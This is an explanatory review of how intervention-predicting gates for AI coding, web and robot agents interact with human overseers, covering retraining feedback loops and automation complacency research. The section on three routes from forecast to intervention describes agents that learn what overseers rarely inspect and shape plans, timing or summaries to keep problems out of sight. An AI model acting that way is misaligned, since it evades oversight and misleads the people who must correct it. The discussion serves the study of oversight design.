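# How an AI Agent's Predictions of Its Overseer Change When the Overseer Intervenes

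## How predicting an intervention can change it

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that works through a task by taking actions such as reading files, running commands, filling in web forms and sending messages. It can make damaging mistakes, such as deleting the wrong folder, so the people who use it generally keep a way to stop it. The *overseer* is the person who can approve, correct or stop the agent's actions. In everyday use, this is usually the person who set the task. An *intervention* is any act by which the overseer stops, corrects, refuses or takes over an action. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm from the system. Interventions are a means to that end. They are much easier to count than harms, and researchers have begun to predict them.

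Coding agents, which write and run software on a developer's machine, are the clearest example. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the company's coding agent, Claude Code, asked by default before it ran a command or modified a file. This remained the default until August 2026. In each such *request*, the agent shows the action it proposes and waits for the overseer to approve or refuse it. Users receive dozens or hundreds of requests a day and approve 97% of them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), though they reject 39% of the plans that the agent submits for approval. Approving a predictable request takes some of the developer's attention and changes nothing, so the agent could save that attention by predicting the answer and asking only when the answer is in doubt.

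That takes an *intervention model*, a learned model that estimates the probability that the overseer would intervene on a given action. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, write the quantity as

$$p(y_t = 1 \mid o_t, \hat{a}_t, \tau_{t-1})$$

Here $y_t$ is 1 if the overseer intervenes at step $t$ and 0 otherwise, $o_t$ is the current state of the web page, $\hat{a}_t$ is the action the agent proposes, and $\tau_{t-1}$ is the history of the session up to that point. The training data came from 400 web-browsing sessions in which 20 people worked alongside an agent and could pause it or take over. The model is trained to predict what the person does, and the formula has no term for whether the action is wrong.

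The *gate* is the rule that turns the model's estimate into a decision to proceed, ask or block. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) describes a coding agent whose gate applies two thresholds to a score, which is higher when an action looks more acceptable. Above 0.90, the agent proceeds silently and the action appears only in a summary of the session. Between 0.20 and 0.90, the agent also proceeds, but adds a line that flags the action for later inspection. Below 0.20, it stops and asks. The agent applies fixed rules, such as a ban on writing to the production configuration, before it uses the score.

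A gate can decide whether to allow an agent's action without predicting how the overseer would react. For example, the classifier behind Claude Code's newer "auto mode" instead checks whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. Overseers' past behaviour still affects how the classifier is tested, because Anthropic used a set of 52 real cases of an agent overstepping, some of which came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action.

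### Three routes from a forecast to a different intervention

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast of an intervention can influence the outcome it predicts once a gate uses it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions performative. Here, the influence can happen in three ways.

A prediction can most directly change an intervention by changing what the overseer sees. If the model predicts no intervention and the gate lets the action run, the overseer has no request to refuse. They may still be watching. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports that 57% of 203 surveyed developers watch the agent's output and step in when needed. But they have little chance to stop a command that finishes in a second. The prediction then comes true partly because the gate acted on it, and it would have come true whether the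 action was good or bad.

The requests a gate has already shown an overseer can also affect how closely they check the next one, so the same person can give a different answer about the same action. This effect could go in either direction. Anthropic reports a study in which paid testers worked through a coding session while a single permission prompt showed a plainly dangerous command. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, which suggests that a gate that sends fewer requests might leave the overseer more attentive to the ones that remain. But in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) expect that people who seldom have to intervene will lose track of what the system is doing and then handle the rare important case badly. Checking an automated system less closely than its real failure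 rate warrants is usually called automation complacency. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who gave their agents more autonomy also approved actions without close review more often in 48 of the 77 pairings of activity and action type compared. This is consistent with complacency, but it could just as well be that trusting people do both.

The agent can also change what it attempts. When the classifier in Claude Code blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and an instruction to find a safer path and not to work around the block. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, control returns to the human. The agent's next action after a block is therefore a response to the block, as the designers intended. Mitchell and colleagues describe an unwelcome response, in which an agent that can predict what its overseer is unlikely to inspect chooses plans, explanations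 or timing that keep a problem out of sight. This can begin without any scheming, because training an agent on approvals reinforces whatever won approval, and a smooth summary that discourages checking may win it as reliably as good work does.

Designers can limit this last route. In Hedwig, the language model that proposes actions never receives the gate's scores or weights. But it does receive the developer's past corrections as text snippets when they are relevant to the current task, so it still has some information about what this developer objects to.

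### How retraining closes the loop

These effects matter more when developers update the intervention model. If the model stayed fixed, they could measure its errors once and accept them. But preferences shift and agents improve, so the natural remedy is *retraining*, which means fitting the model again on data gathered while the previous version was in use. The old gate affects those data, because the overseer saw only a selection of actions, had whatever attention the earlier requests had left, and was responding to an agent that may have adapted to earlier refusals.

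Hedwig retrains after every decision. Its gate is a logistic regression over 13 features of the proposed action, including the size of the change, its security sensitivity, and the number of earlier approvals and denials. After five approvals on a utility file, Hedwig applies less scrutiny to that file in later sessions, and after three denials on a file that defines a public interface, it applies more. As scrutiny of a file falls, the developer makes fewer live decisions about it, so Hedwig gets less evidence that could raise the scrutiny again. To provide some protection, Hedwig also records how carefully the developer reviews changes, and it lets the developer revoke trust in one area of the code without resetting the rest. Shukla and colleagues tested the system only on synthetic histories of cautious and permissive developers, so how well this protection works is unknown.

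When an agent acts without requesting approval, the overseer gives no verdict on the action. Statisticians call labels selective when they exist only for cases that an earlier decision sent for review. A developer who records every unreviewed action as "no intervention" is treating missing labels as approvals. Repeating the cycle of prediction and retraining does not necessarily make the model worse each time. It might lead to a performatively stable model, one that retraining on the data it produces would leave unchanged, but a stable model can still make many wrong predictions.

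### A thousand actions

The following example is hypothetical, and its numbers are invented except for the starting intervention rate of 3%, which matches the share of permission requests that Claude Code users refuse.

A coding agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 40 are faulty. Of these faults, 24 are obvious, such as a command to delete a folder that the developer clearly needs. The other 16 are hard to spot, such as a script that silently drops some of the records it should keep. The overseer sees all 1,000 actions and intervenes 30 times, stopping the 24 obvious faults and 6 harmless actions that looked alarming. The 16 hard-to-spot faults run.

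A developer now trains a gate on those 30 stops, and the agent proposes another 1,000 actions with the same mix. The gate sends about 100 of them to the overseer, including 20 of the conspicuous faults and 5 of the harmless actions that the overseer would have stopped. The overseer is as alert as before, stops those 25 and approves the rest. In total, 20 faults run. Four are conspicuous faults that the gate did not send. The other 16 are inconspicuous and would have run even if the gate had sent them all, because this overseer does not notice them.

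The gate cuts requests from 1,000 to 100, and the share that lead to a stop rises from 3% to 25%, which would look like success on a dashboard. It still sends the overseer 25 of the 30 actions they would have stopped, which is good for a predictor. But as interventions fall from 30 to 25, the faults that run rise from 16 to 20, and the number of interventions alone doesn't show that increase or how much harm it does. Four more faults may be worth accepting for 900 fewer interruptions if the faults are easy to undo, but the harm could be severe if one of them wipes a database. The comparison also generously assumes that the overseer would read all 1,000 requests with steady care.

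The new log makes the problem worse in the next round of training. It records 25 stops and roughly 900 actions that nobody stopped, including the four conspicuous faults that got past the gate. A developer who treats every unstopped action as approved will teach the next model that actions like these four are safe.

The example is designed to isolate one route, so it changes only what the overseer sees. Two variations, both without a gate, produce the same count in other ways.

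| Situation | Interventions | Faults that run |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer sees every action | 30 | 16 |
| Gate sends about 100 actions to the overseer | 25 | 20 |
| No gate, and the agent makes five fewer conspicuous faults | 25 | 16 |
| No gate, and the overseer misses five conspicuous faults | 25 | 21 |

The count can therefore fall from 30 to 25 because of a gate, a better agent or a more tired overseer. It depends on the agent's competence, the overseer's vigilance and how many actions reach the overseer, so it doesn't measure competence or vigilance alone. Gaube and colleagues help explain why by treating monitoring as signal detection, in which the overseer gathers cues until the evidence warrants stepping in. An intervention needs a visible cue, a person who notices it and reads it correctly, and the means to act. If any of these is missing, the log shows no intervention, just as it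 would for flawless work. Guo and colleagues left a group of participants they call "hands-off" out of training and testing because the group contributed no interventions to predict. Those people may have had nothing to correct, or they may have let mistakes go.

Real intervention counts are just as hard to interpret on their own. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that interventions per session among the company's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. The fall looks like progress because the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same months. The same analysis found that new users interrupt the agent in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. Anthropic plausibly attributes this difference to how people supervise the agent rather than to how well it performs. Newcomers tend to approve each action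 in advance and so have little left to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Many interruptions also have nothing to do with a faulty action. In 7% of cases, the user had received enough help to carry on alone.

California used to require manufacturers testing self-driving cars to report every "disengagement", meaning any deactivation of the autonomous mode, including precautionary and routine ones. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles has now dropped the requirement because, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, it "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Commenters had also pressed for the change, partly to escape the burden of reporting. Manufacturers must still report when a test driver takes over, but only if the takeover responds to a malfunction or degradation that keeps the system from driving reliably.

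### Three views and what divides them

Guo and colleagues want agents to learn when their users would step in, ask at those moments, and otherwise carry on. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the overseer's judgement is scarce and weakens when the system seldom requires it, so designers should build in the friction, practice and rest that maintain it. Anthropic argues that people already approve routine requests without reading them, and that a trained classifier should handle these while humans keep reviewing high-stakes changes.

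These views differ on four questions. Does an overseer who is spared 900 requests review the remaining 100 more carefully, or turn to other work? If developers keep retraining the model on behaviour that its predecessor helped to shape, does the model stabilise, and if so, is the result good? Does the model learn which actions are faulty, or only which faults people notice? What does an agent do differently once it can act on the forecast?

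## The view that agents should predict interventions and ask less often

One argument for predicting interventions is that a question interrupts the overseer, who has to leave other work and then find the way back into it. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites a finding by Meyer and colleagues that developers needed 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an on-screen interruption while fixing a bug, and 30 to 60 minutes during architecture or security work. Recovering from a request to approve a routine command surely takes less time in most cases, but these requests come by the dozen, often from more than one agent. According to *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, run several tasks side by side and step in when one of them needs an answer.

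People also answer a repeated question less carefully. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), one software practitioner described paying less attention as permission requests became familiar, and another often approved them without much thought when in a hurry. Of the practitioners surveyed, 42.1% sometimes cut short or skip their review of the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) connects frequent confirmation prompts with alarm fatigue, in which people stop responding to alarms because there are too many. If that is right, constant requests provide much less safety than they seem to, and dropping the routine ones would sacrifice little of it.

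Agents also fail to ask when people do have something to say. In the real coding sessions from *SWE-chat* (2026), Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users corrected it after roughly 46% of their prompts. Questions could not have prevented all of those corrections, but the gap is large. Guo and colleagues make the same complaint about web agents, which make decisions that matter to the user without asking and then stop for a needless confirmation. Predicting interventions could help with both problems, because agents would ask when people would otherwise step in, rather than when they would simply approve.

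Holders of this view want agents to ask at the right moments, which usually, but not always, means asking less often. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) used a decision model to choose when an agent should pause for confirmation during a long task. Compared with an agent that asks for confirmation only at the end, this method added requests but reduced task time by 13.54%, because people caught mistakes before the agent had built further work on them. Of the 48 participants, 81% preferred it. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* reaches a similar conclusion mathematically for an agent that lacks a piece of information. The agent can search for the information or ask for it, and can work on other things while a question is pending. The more work it has that doesn't depend on the answer, the sooner it may be worth asking.

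Asking less often doesn't necessarily save time either. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested rules that people wrote in advance, a simple substitute for a forecast. Participants with such rules received 10.9 prompts on average, while participants without them decided on all 18 actions, but the total time spent on interventions did not reliably fall. Participants also approved 133 of the 199 overreaching actions that their own rules referred to them, so people can approve overreach even in cases where they chose to be asked.

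### Learning when web users step in

Guo and colleagues built the most complete version of the idea for language-model agents. Their 20 participants browsed the web with CowPilot, a Chrome extension in which GPT-4o proposes each step, highlights it on the page and carries it out unless the user pauses it or takes over. Each participant did ten set tasks, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for under $2,000, and ten tasks of their own choosing. The resulting 400 sessions form a dataset called CowCorpus. On the set tasks, the agent took an average of 7.1 steps per session and the person took 1.6.

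People sometimes intervened because the agent had clicked the wrong thing, got stuck in a loop, or met a captcha or drop-down menu it couldn't operate. At other times, the user had never stated a preference, such as a brand of toothpaste, and noticed the omission only when the agent was about to choose. An agent that predicts all these interventions will ask about preferences as well as mistakes. Proponents of this view consider this a merit, because they want the agent to ask wherever the person wants a say.

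The participants also differed from one another. The researchers measured how often each person intervened, how many steps they took relative to the agent, how late in the session they did so, and how often they gave control back. A clustering algorithm then sorted them into four styles:

- "Collaborative" users stepped in early and briefly, then returned control.
- "Hands-on" users intervened often, mostly late, and traded control back and forth.
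- "Takeover" users intervened rarely and late, and tended to finish the task themselves.
- "Hands-off" users hardly intervened.

The researcher chooses how many groups the algorithm returns, and there were 20 participants, so the groups are best read as convenient descriptions. Other participants might well divide differently.

The intervention model receives the web page at each step as a screenshot and a text outline. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned two open models, Gemma 27B and LLaVA 8B, to output one marker for asking the user and another for carrying on. They used 1,247 steps for training and 251 steps from other sessions for testing. They then fine-tuned LLaVA further on each of the three styles that involve interventions. These versions generally did best on their own group, but the hands-on model beat the takeover model on takeover users, who had supplied only 11 interventions for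 training.

The table gives the main results. Precision is the share of predicted interventions that happened, recall is the share of real interventions that the model predicted, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

| Predictor | Step accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Timing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never predicts an intervention | 0.853 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always predicts one | 0.147 | 0.147 | 1.000 | 0.257 | 0.151 |
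| Claude 4 Sonnet, no examples | 0.681 | 0.179 | 0.324 | 0.231 | 0.293 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, two examples and reasoning | 0.641 | 0.221 | 0.568 | 0.318 | 0.243 |
| LLaVA 8B, fine-tuned | 0.817 | 0.471 | 0.216 | 0.296 | 0.201 |
| Gemma 27B, fine-tuned | 0.853 | 0.500 | 0.216 | 0.302 | 0.303 |

Accuracy is a poor measure here because people don't intervene at most steps. These rates imply 37 interventions among the 251 test steps, so a model that never predicts one is right 85.3% of the time. Fine-tuned Gemma gets the same score. It predicted 16 interventions, of which 8 were real, and missed the other 29. The reported improvement of "61.4–63.4%" is in percentage points and compares the models with their own scores before fine-tuning, which were far below the never-predict baseline. Untuned Gemma, for example, predicted an intervention at nearly nine steps in ten.

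Fine-tuning therefore made the models much more selective, which matters if the complaint is that agents ask too often. Gemini, given two worked examples and room to reason, caught 21 of the 37 interventions but raised about 95 alarms. Its F1 is slightly higher than Gemma's. The choice between them as a gate depends on how much worse a missed intervention is than a needless question, which F1 does not measure. Today's models may predict better than these, but a preference the user has never expressed will stay hard to predict.

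The researchers also wanted to reward a model for asking at the right moment. Their Perfect Timing Score for each real intervention is

$$\text{PTS} = \frac{1}{\sigma(1)}\;\sigma\Big(c - \alpha \sum_i d_i^2\Big)$$

where $c$ is 1 if the model predicts the intervention at the exact step and 0 otherwise, $d_i$ is the number of steps by which each earlier false alarm came too soon, $\alpha$ is 0.2, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. An exact prediction with no false alarms scores 1. If the model also raised a false alarm three steps earlier, the score drops to about 0.42. Taken literally, the formula would give about 0.68 to a model that never raises an alarm, but the published results give that model 0, so the scoring must include some further rule for missed interventions. Gemma's lead over Claude on this measure, 0.303 to 0.293, is too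 small to mean much with 37 interventions.

### What users thought of it

For the live test, Guo and colleagues put the LLaVA style models into a new extension, PlowPilot, which uses the same agent as CowPilot but prompts the user only when the model predicts that the user is likely to intervene. They invited all 20 original participants back. Four returned, and 12 new people joined them. All 16 rated PlowPilot on six seven-point scales, and their ratings averaged 36.8% higher than the earlier ratings of CowPilot. The score for finishing faster than without an agent rose from 4.05 to 5.25.

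That is decent evidence that people find an agent of this kind more pleasant to use, but it is weaker as a measurement of the gate's effect. Most of the 16 had never used the older extension, so the comparison is largely between different people at different times. The researchers justify pooling the new and returning participants by reporting no significant difference between them, but for two of the six scales they report only a p-value above 0.01, so the difference could still be significant at the usual 0.05 level. The scales also cover only effort, control, preferences and speed, and not how many errors the user caught or missed.

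The missing count matters because recall was low. The researchers made the style versions from a general LLaVA model that caught 8 of the 37 test interventions. Those interventions came from people who were watching the agent and could stop it at any step, whereas PlowPilot's users were happier partly because they no longer had to monitor it continuously. If their models performed about as well as the general one, the agent carried on without prompting them most of the times a watchful user would have stepped in. Some of those times would have involved a minor preference, such as a brand of toothpaste, and others an error, such as a wrong purchase, but a satisfaction score doesn't distinguish between them.

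### Human gates and robot gates

Roboticists had worked on the same problem for years before web agents existed. In imitation learning, a robot learns to choose actions by copying an expert. Its small errors lead it into situations that the expert never demonstrated, where it makes larger errors. The DAgger algorithm addresses this by letting the robot act while the expert labels each situation with the right action. This works but takes a lot of the expert's time. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes two ways to reduce that time. In human-gated learning, the expert watches and takes over when necessary, and in robot-gated learning, the robot requests help.

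In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) used a human gate, in which a driver took control of a car whenever it seemed to be heading for trouble, steered it back to safety and then returned control. The learner started from ordinary demonstrations, and after each round of driving it trained again on those plus the recoveries. The driver still has to watch constantly, and the researchers say the method is unsuitable where a person can't recognise danger and react quickly. But their work also gave an early sign that the timing of interventions is informative. They trained several neural networks on the same task, measured the policy's "doubt" by how much the networks disagreed, and recorded the doubt each time a person took over. They then set a threshold at the average of the last quarter of these records. In simulation, cars that started in situations below the threshold crashed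 12 times less often per metre than cars that started above it.

*Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016) introduces SafeDAgger, which trains a second network to predict, without consulting the expert, whether the car's steering would differ from the expert's by more than a set margin. If so, the expert drives. In a racing simulator, this kept a partly trained car on the track while the expert drove for a small share of the time. The expert was a rule-based program with full knowledge of the road, so unnecessary handovers could not tire or annoy it.

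Disagreement is an imperfect signal, as Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, point out. A robot arm moving through empty space can differ from the expert by a wide margin without harm, while a slight difference can ruin a grasp. Their gate hands over control when a situation is novel, meaning that networks trained on the expert's data disagree about what to do, or when it is risky, meaning that the robot has a low estimated chance of finishing the task. The user sets a budget, such as 1% of time steps, and the algorithm picks its thresholds to match. The researchers also define the burden on the supervisor as

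$$B = C \cdot (L + I)$$

where $C$ is the number of handovers, $L$ is the time lost in switching, and $I$ is the number of actions the person takes in each intervention.

This formula explains why the method allows longer interventions in order to have fewer of them. On a simulated task of threading a ring over a peg, ThriftyDAgger averaged 0.88 requests and 43.6 human actions per successful training episode, while SafeDAgger averaged 3.89 requests and 19.8 human actions. By those averages, ThriftyDAgger burdens people less only if each switch adds the equivalent of more than about eight time steps. After training, the robot completed the task alone in 73 of 100 attempts with ThriftyDAgger, compared with 24 with SafeDAgger and 57 with HG-DAgger.

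The same researchers ran what is probably the best experiment in favour of this view. Ten people supervised three simulated robots while playing a card-matching game between requests. With ThriftyDAgger, they intervened less than with SafeDAgger and found more pairs of cards (33.0 against 17.7), and the robots completed more tasks (9.2 against 3.0). When the same people had to watch all three robots and decide when to step in, they had no time for the game, and the robots completed only 5.1 tasks. Choosing well when to ask therefore freed people's attention and also improved the robots' work. The conditions were favourable, though, because a robot's failure was easy to see and each session was short.

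### Learning the overseer's own rule

These robot gates all estimate something about the robot or its situation, whereas an intervention model estimates what the overseer would do. An early precedent is *Trial without Error* (2017), in which researchers trained a "Blocker" to imitate a person's decisions about which moves in a video game were catastrophic. Any such model has few interventions to learn from when a dangerous action is rare, however bad its consequences. In Space Invaders, a person would have had to label for a long time before the data included certain dangerous shots, so the researchers began episodes from an altered starting position during the labelling phase.

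*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) brings the idea back to robot gating. Its gate gives each action a score. Training pushes the score towards −1 for the action the expert chose, and towards +1 for the robot's action if it differs from the expert's by more than a margin. The robot asks for help when its planned action scores in the top 5%. On a driving task with a budget of 2,000 expert steps, the trained policy succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 58% for a policy trained with ThriftyDAgger's gate and 84% for the expert.

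But the expert was again a neural network. Cai and colleagues programmed it to intervene whenever the robot's action differed from its own by more than a set margin, and they trained the gate on the assumption that experts behave this way. So the experiment shows that a gate can recover a rule of the assumed form, but it doesn't test whether people follow that rule. Some methods rely even more on interventions, treating each one as a penalty on the steps before it.

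Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, checked the assumption with real people and found it wanting. Eight participants supervised simulated robot arms over 24 runs. The quality of the robot's action, measured against the best available action, was almost the same at the moments when people took over as at the moments when they didn't. What separated the two was progress. If $V^*(s_t)$ is the estimated value of the situation at time $t$, in terms of expected success, people tended to intervene when

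$$V^*(s_t) - V^*(s_{t-k})$$

was small or negative, which means that the last $k$ steps had achieved little or made things worse. The researchers built a simulated overseer on this rule and used it to rank six learning algorithms. The ranking matched one from real participants exactly, while a simulated overseer that reacted to single bad actions matched less well. Six algorithms and a handful of people make a small test, but a direct one.

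The result fits what Guo and colleagues found with web agents. When they removed the record of the user's earlier actions from the input to Claude, Claude's accuracy at predicting interventions fell from 81.4% to 76.3%. The result also suggests that a log that attaches each intervention to the latest action may sometimes point to the wrong one, because someone who steps in once progress has stalled is reacting to the last several actions together. And if an agent deletes a database in one command, no period of poor progress comes first to prompt anyone to intervene.

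Two recent methods use forecasts differently. In *Reward-DAgger* (2026), the robot also asks for help based on its progress, but the estimate comes from a general-purpose model that stays fixed while the robot learns. The method therefore doesn't learn what a particular overseer wants, but its gate never trains on behaviour that it helped to shape. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025), a screen shows the person where the car is predicted to be over the next second, and the person takes over if the path looks dangerous. The algorithm then applies each correction to several of the predicted positions as well, so that the person doesn't have to correct the same mistake repeatedly.

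The table compares what the methods estimate and what is known about effort. The settings differ too much to rank the methods.

| Work | What the gate goes by | Who played the overseer | Human or expert effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly and colleagues | The person's own judgement | Human driver | Continuous watching |
| Zhang and Cho | Predicted disagreement with the expert | Rule-based program | Expert drove 7.11% of the time without traffic and 10.81% with it |
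| Hoque and colleagues | Novelty, or risk of failing the task | Ten people | 7.9 interventions, against 22.1 with SafeDAgger and 10.6 when people decided |
| Cai and colleagues, adaptive gate | The expert's intervention rule | Neural network | About 400 expert steps on a navigation task, against 2,000 with ThriftyDAgger |
| Cai and colleagues, displayed forecast | The person's judgement, aided by a predicted path | Human driver | Person in control for 29% of steps, against 32% to 69% with six other methods |
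| Guo and colleagues | Predicted intervention by the user | 16 web users | Higher ratings |

On balance, the robot experiments support the claim that a gate can save a lot of effort without making the robot perform worse, and sometimes improves its performance. They provide weaker support for the specific claim about predicting people, because the gate that learned an intervention rule learned it from a machine, and the gate that learned from people was tested on how much its users liked it.

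### How long the studies lasted

Nearly all of this evidence comes from short sessions. Participants in CowCorpus spent about 60 to 90 minutes in total. In the study with three robots, each method ran for 350 time steps, and the driving experiment with displayed forecasts took 12 minutes. Longer studies of related tools tend to lose participants. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026) followed a coding assistant that offered help unprompted, and the number of machines actively using it fell from 18 to 8 within five days.

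An hour-long session can show whether a gate interrupts at sensible moments, but not how six months of using it would affect an overseer. By then, overseers may have lost the knowledge of the project that once let them spot a bad command, an old worry known as the irony of automation. Rare, well-chosen questions might instead keep them sharper than constant ones would. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same overseers for those six months and plant known faults, both among the actions the gate sends for approval and among those it lets through.

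## The view that being asked less makes overseers worse

Mitchell and colleagues expect that long use of capable agents makes people worse at overseeing them, which they sum up as "oversight degrades the overseer". To catch an agent's mistake, a person has to know the work, know what the agent has been doing and be willing to think hard about it, and they argue that long use of automation erodes all three. They also argue that because developers train agents on what people approve, less careful checking leads training to reward whatever gets careless approval, which may include the agent's habits that made overseers careless.

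Mitchell and colleagues don't want agents to ask about everything. They list approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve, among the problems with current agents, and they recommend limits on autonomy that reserve the overseer's attention for decisions that need human judgement. Guo and colleagues could agree with all of that, but the two groups disagree about the time between requests. Guo and colleagues count it as time saved, whereas Mitchell and colleagues worry that the overseer gets out of practice and loses track of the agent during that time, and so is less able to answer the next request.

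The argument is a chain of five claims, and the support for them varies a lot.

| Claim | Support that Mitchell and colleagues offer |
|---|---|
| Long use of automation weakens skill and awareness | Decades of research on automation, and early studies of language-model tools |
| Weakened overseers approve with less scrutiny | Studies and self-reports of people who use coding agents |
| Developers use people's approvals to train or evaluate agents | Descriptions of common practice |
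| Training then favours output that discourages scrutiny | Proposed, by analogy with flattery in chatbots |
| Such output weakens overseers further | Proposed, by the same analogy |

For language models, even the documented claims rest on fairly thin evidence. Mitchell and colleagues cite initial evidence that people who write essays with a language model show reduced brain connectivity, but that is at best an indirect sign of how well someone can catch an agent's mistakes. They also cite experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and who assumed that code was correct if it passed its unit tests (small automatic checks of individual functions). These shortcuts are risky, but a developer might take them on the first day with an agent. Showing decline requires comparing the same people over time, or comparing people who have worked with different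 kinds of automation. Most evidence of that sort comes from older research on factories and cockpits.

### What automation leaves for people to do

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is mainly about industrial process plants. Designers automated the parts of the job they knew how to automate and left the operator to watch the system and take over when it failed. The irony, in her account, is that operators can do this well only if they have been controlling the process all along.

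Skill is part of what the operator loses. Experienced operators change a setting with few adjustments and the process moves smoothly to its new level, whereas beginners overshoot and the process swings back and forth. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent a long time monitoring may have only a beginner's skill when they take over. Operators also tend to take over when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.

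Knowledge of how the process behaves fades too. People retrieve knowledge more easily the more often they use it, and they build this kind of knowledge only by acting and seeing the result. Bainbridge noted that the former manual operators who monitored the first automated plants were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have. Software may be at a similar point, since many developers who now review agents' code learned by writing their own. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people who learn a task with an agent may never acquire the skills needed to oversee it.

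The operator also loses track of what is happening now. Bainbridge reports that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over without warning has no such preparation. Researchers now call this kind of knowledge *situation awareness*, which means perceiving and understanding the relevant state of the system and its surroundings. Pilots can lose it while awake and at the controls. Training slides by SA Technologies list the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg, which possibly happened because the crew entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant an angle of 3.3 degrees.

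Watching more closely does not help much. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. An automatic alarm therefore has to monitor the process, and someone has to notice when the alarm fails. The gate on an AI agent is such an alarm. If it lets a bad action through, the person best placed to notice is an overseer who has learned that the gate usually works. Plants sometimes made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

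Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely intervene. By this reasoning, an overseer whose gate cuts requests from 1,000 to 100 needs training that they would not need with a worse gate.

Some of this applies only partly to AI agents, because an agent that has asked for approval can wait, while an aircraft keeps flying as the pilot works out what is wrong. Bainbridge makes a similar distinction and recommends automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap. A developer who has lost track of a session can spend twenty minutes reading before answering a request, and so loses time rather than control, provided they take that time. Losing track matters more for an action that the gate didn't send for approval, because nothing pauses while the developer catches up. The loss of knowledge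 applies fully to agents, because a developer who no longer understands the database cannot judge a command that alters it, however long the agent waits.

Overseers can also go wrong by checking too much. Bainbridge describes a study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and had the extra work of checking the computer.

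### Experiments with reliable automation

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, provided the first experimental evidence that reliable automation can make people miss its failures. In four 30-minute sessions on a simple flight simulator, forty people kept an aircraft on target and managed its fuel by hand, while an automated system handled engine malfunctions but sometimes failed. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants, either high or low, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with constant reliability detected substantially fewer of the automation's failures than people with variable reliability. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and reliability made no difference.

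The participants could therefore see the failures when they had nothing else to do. When they were busy, reliable automation changed where they looked, so they missed failures. This matters for AI agents because their overseers are usually busy too, often with other agents.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes how Bagheri and Jamieson later repeated the experiment with 24 people and an eye tracker. In each ten-minute block, 16 malfunctions appeared on four engine gauges. High-reliability automation corrected 87.5% of them and left two for the person to catch, while low-reliability automation corrected 56.25% and left seven. The person had ten seconds to respond to each failure and received no notice of a miss. People with constantly high-reliability automation had the worst detection rate of any group and also looked at the gauges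 less.

The two studies suggest slightly different reasons why people miss automation failures. In Parasuraman and colleagues' study, the contrast was between constant and variable reliability, which suggests that monotony was the cause. In the repeat, people whose automation was constantly poor detected more failures than people whose automation was constantly good, which suggests that the cause was trust or a lack of practice. The repeat can't show which explanation is right, because each group had only about six people, and those with the good automation had only 24 failures to find in two hours, against 84 for those with the poor automation.

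Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. The review also covers automation bias, in which people rely on an imperfect decision aid and so miss problems it doesn't flag or follow its wrong advice. According to the review, neither training nor instructions prevent this bias, and it can affect teams as well as individuals. These findings cast doubt on whether telling overseers to be careful would fix the problem. They also cast some doubt on one of the many remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose, which is to train people to read AI output sceptically.

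Overseers need to respond to failures as well as notice them. Gaube and colleagues distinguish error detection from handover, in which a person takes over after a system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. An experiment on handover automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules. People with lower situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the expert system failed. The amount of control they had while it was working strongly affected how much awareness they lost. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* followed this up in 1999, starting from the idea that intermediate levels of automation might keep the operator involved. An AI agent works at one such level when it offers the overseer three plans to choose from, and Mitchell and colleagues suggest something similar for consequential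 actions.

### When a missed fault is not complacency

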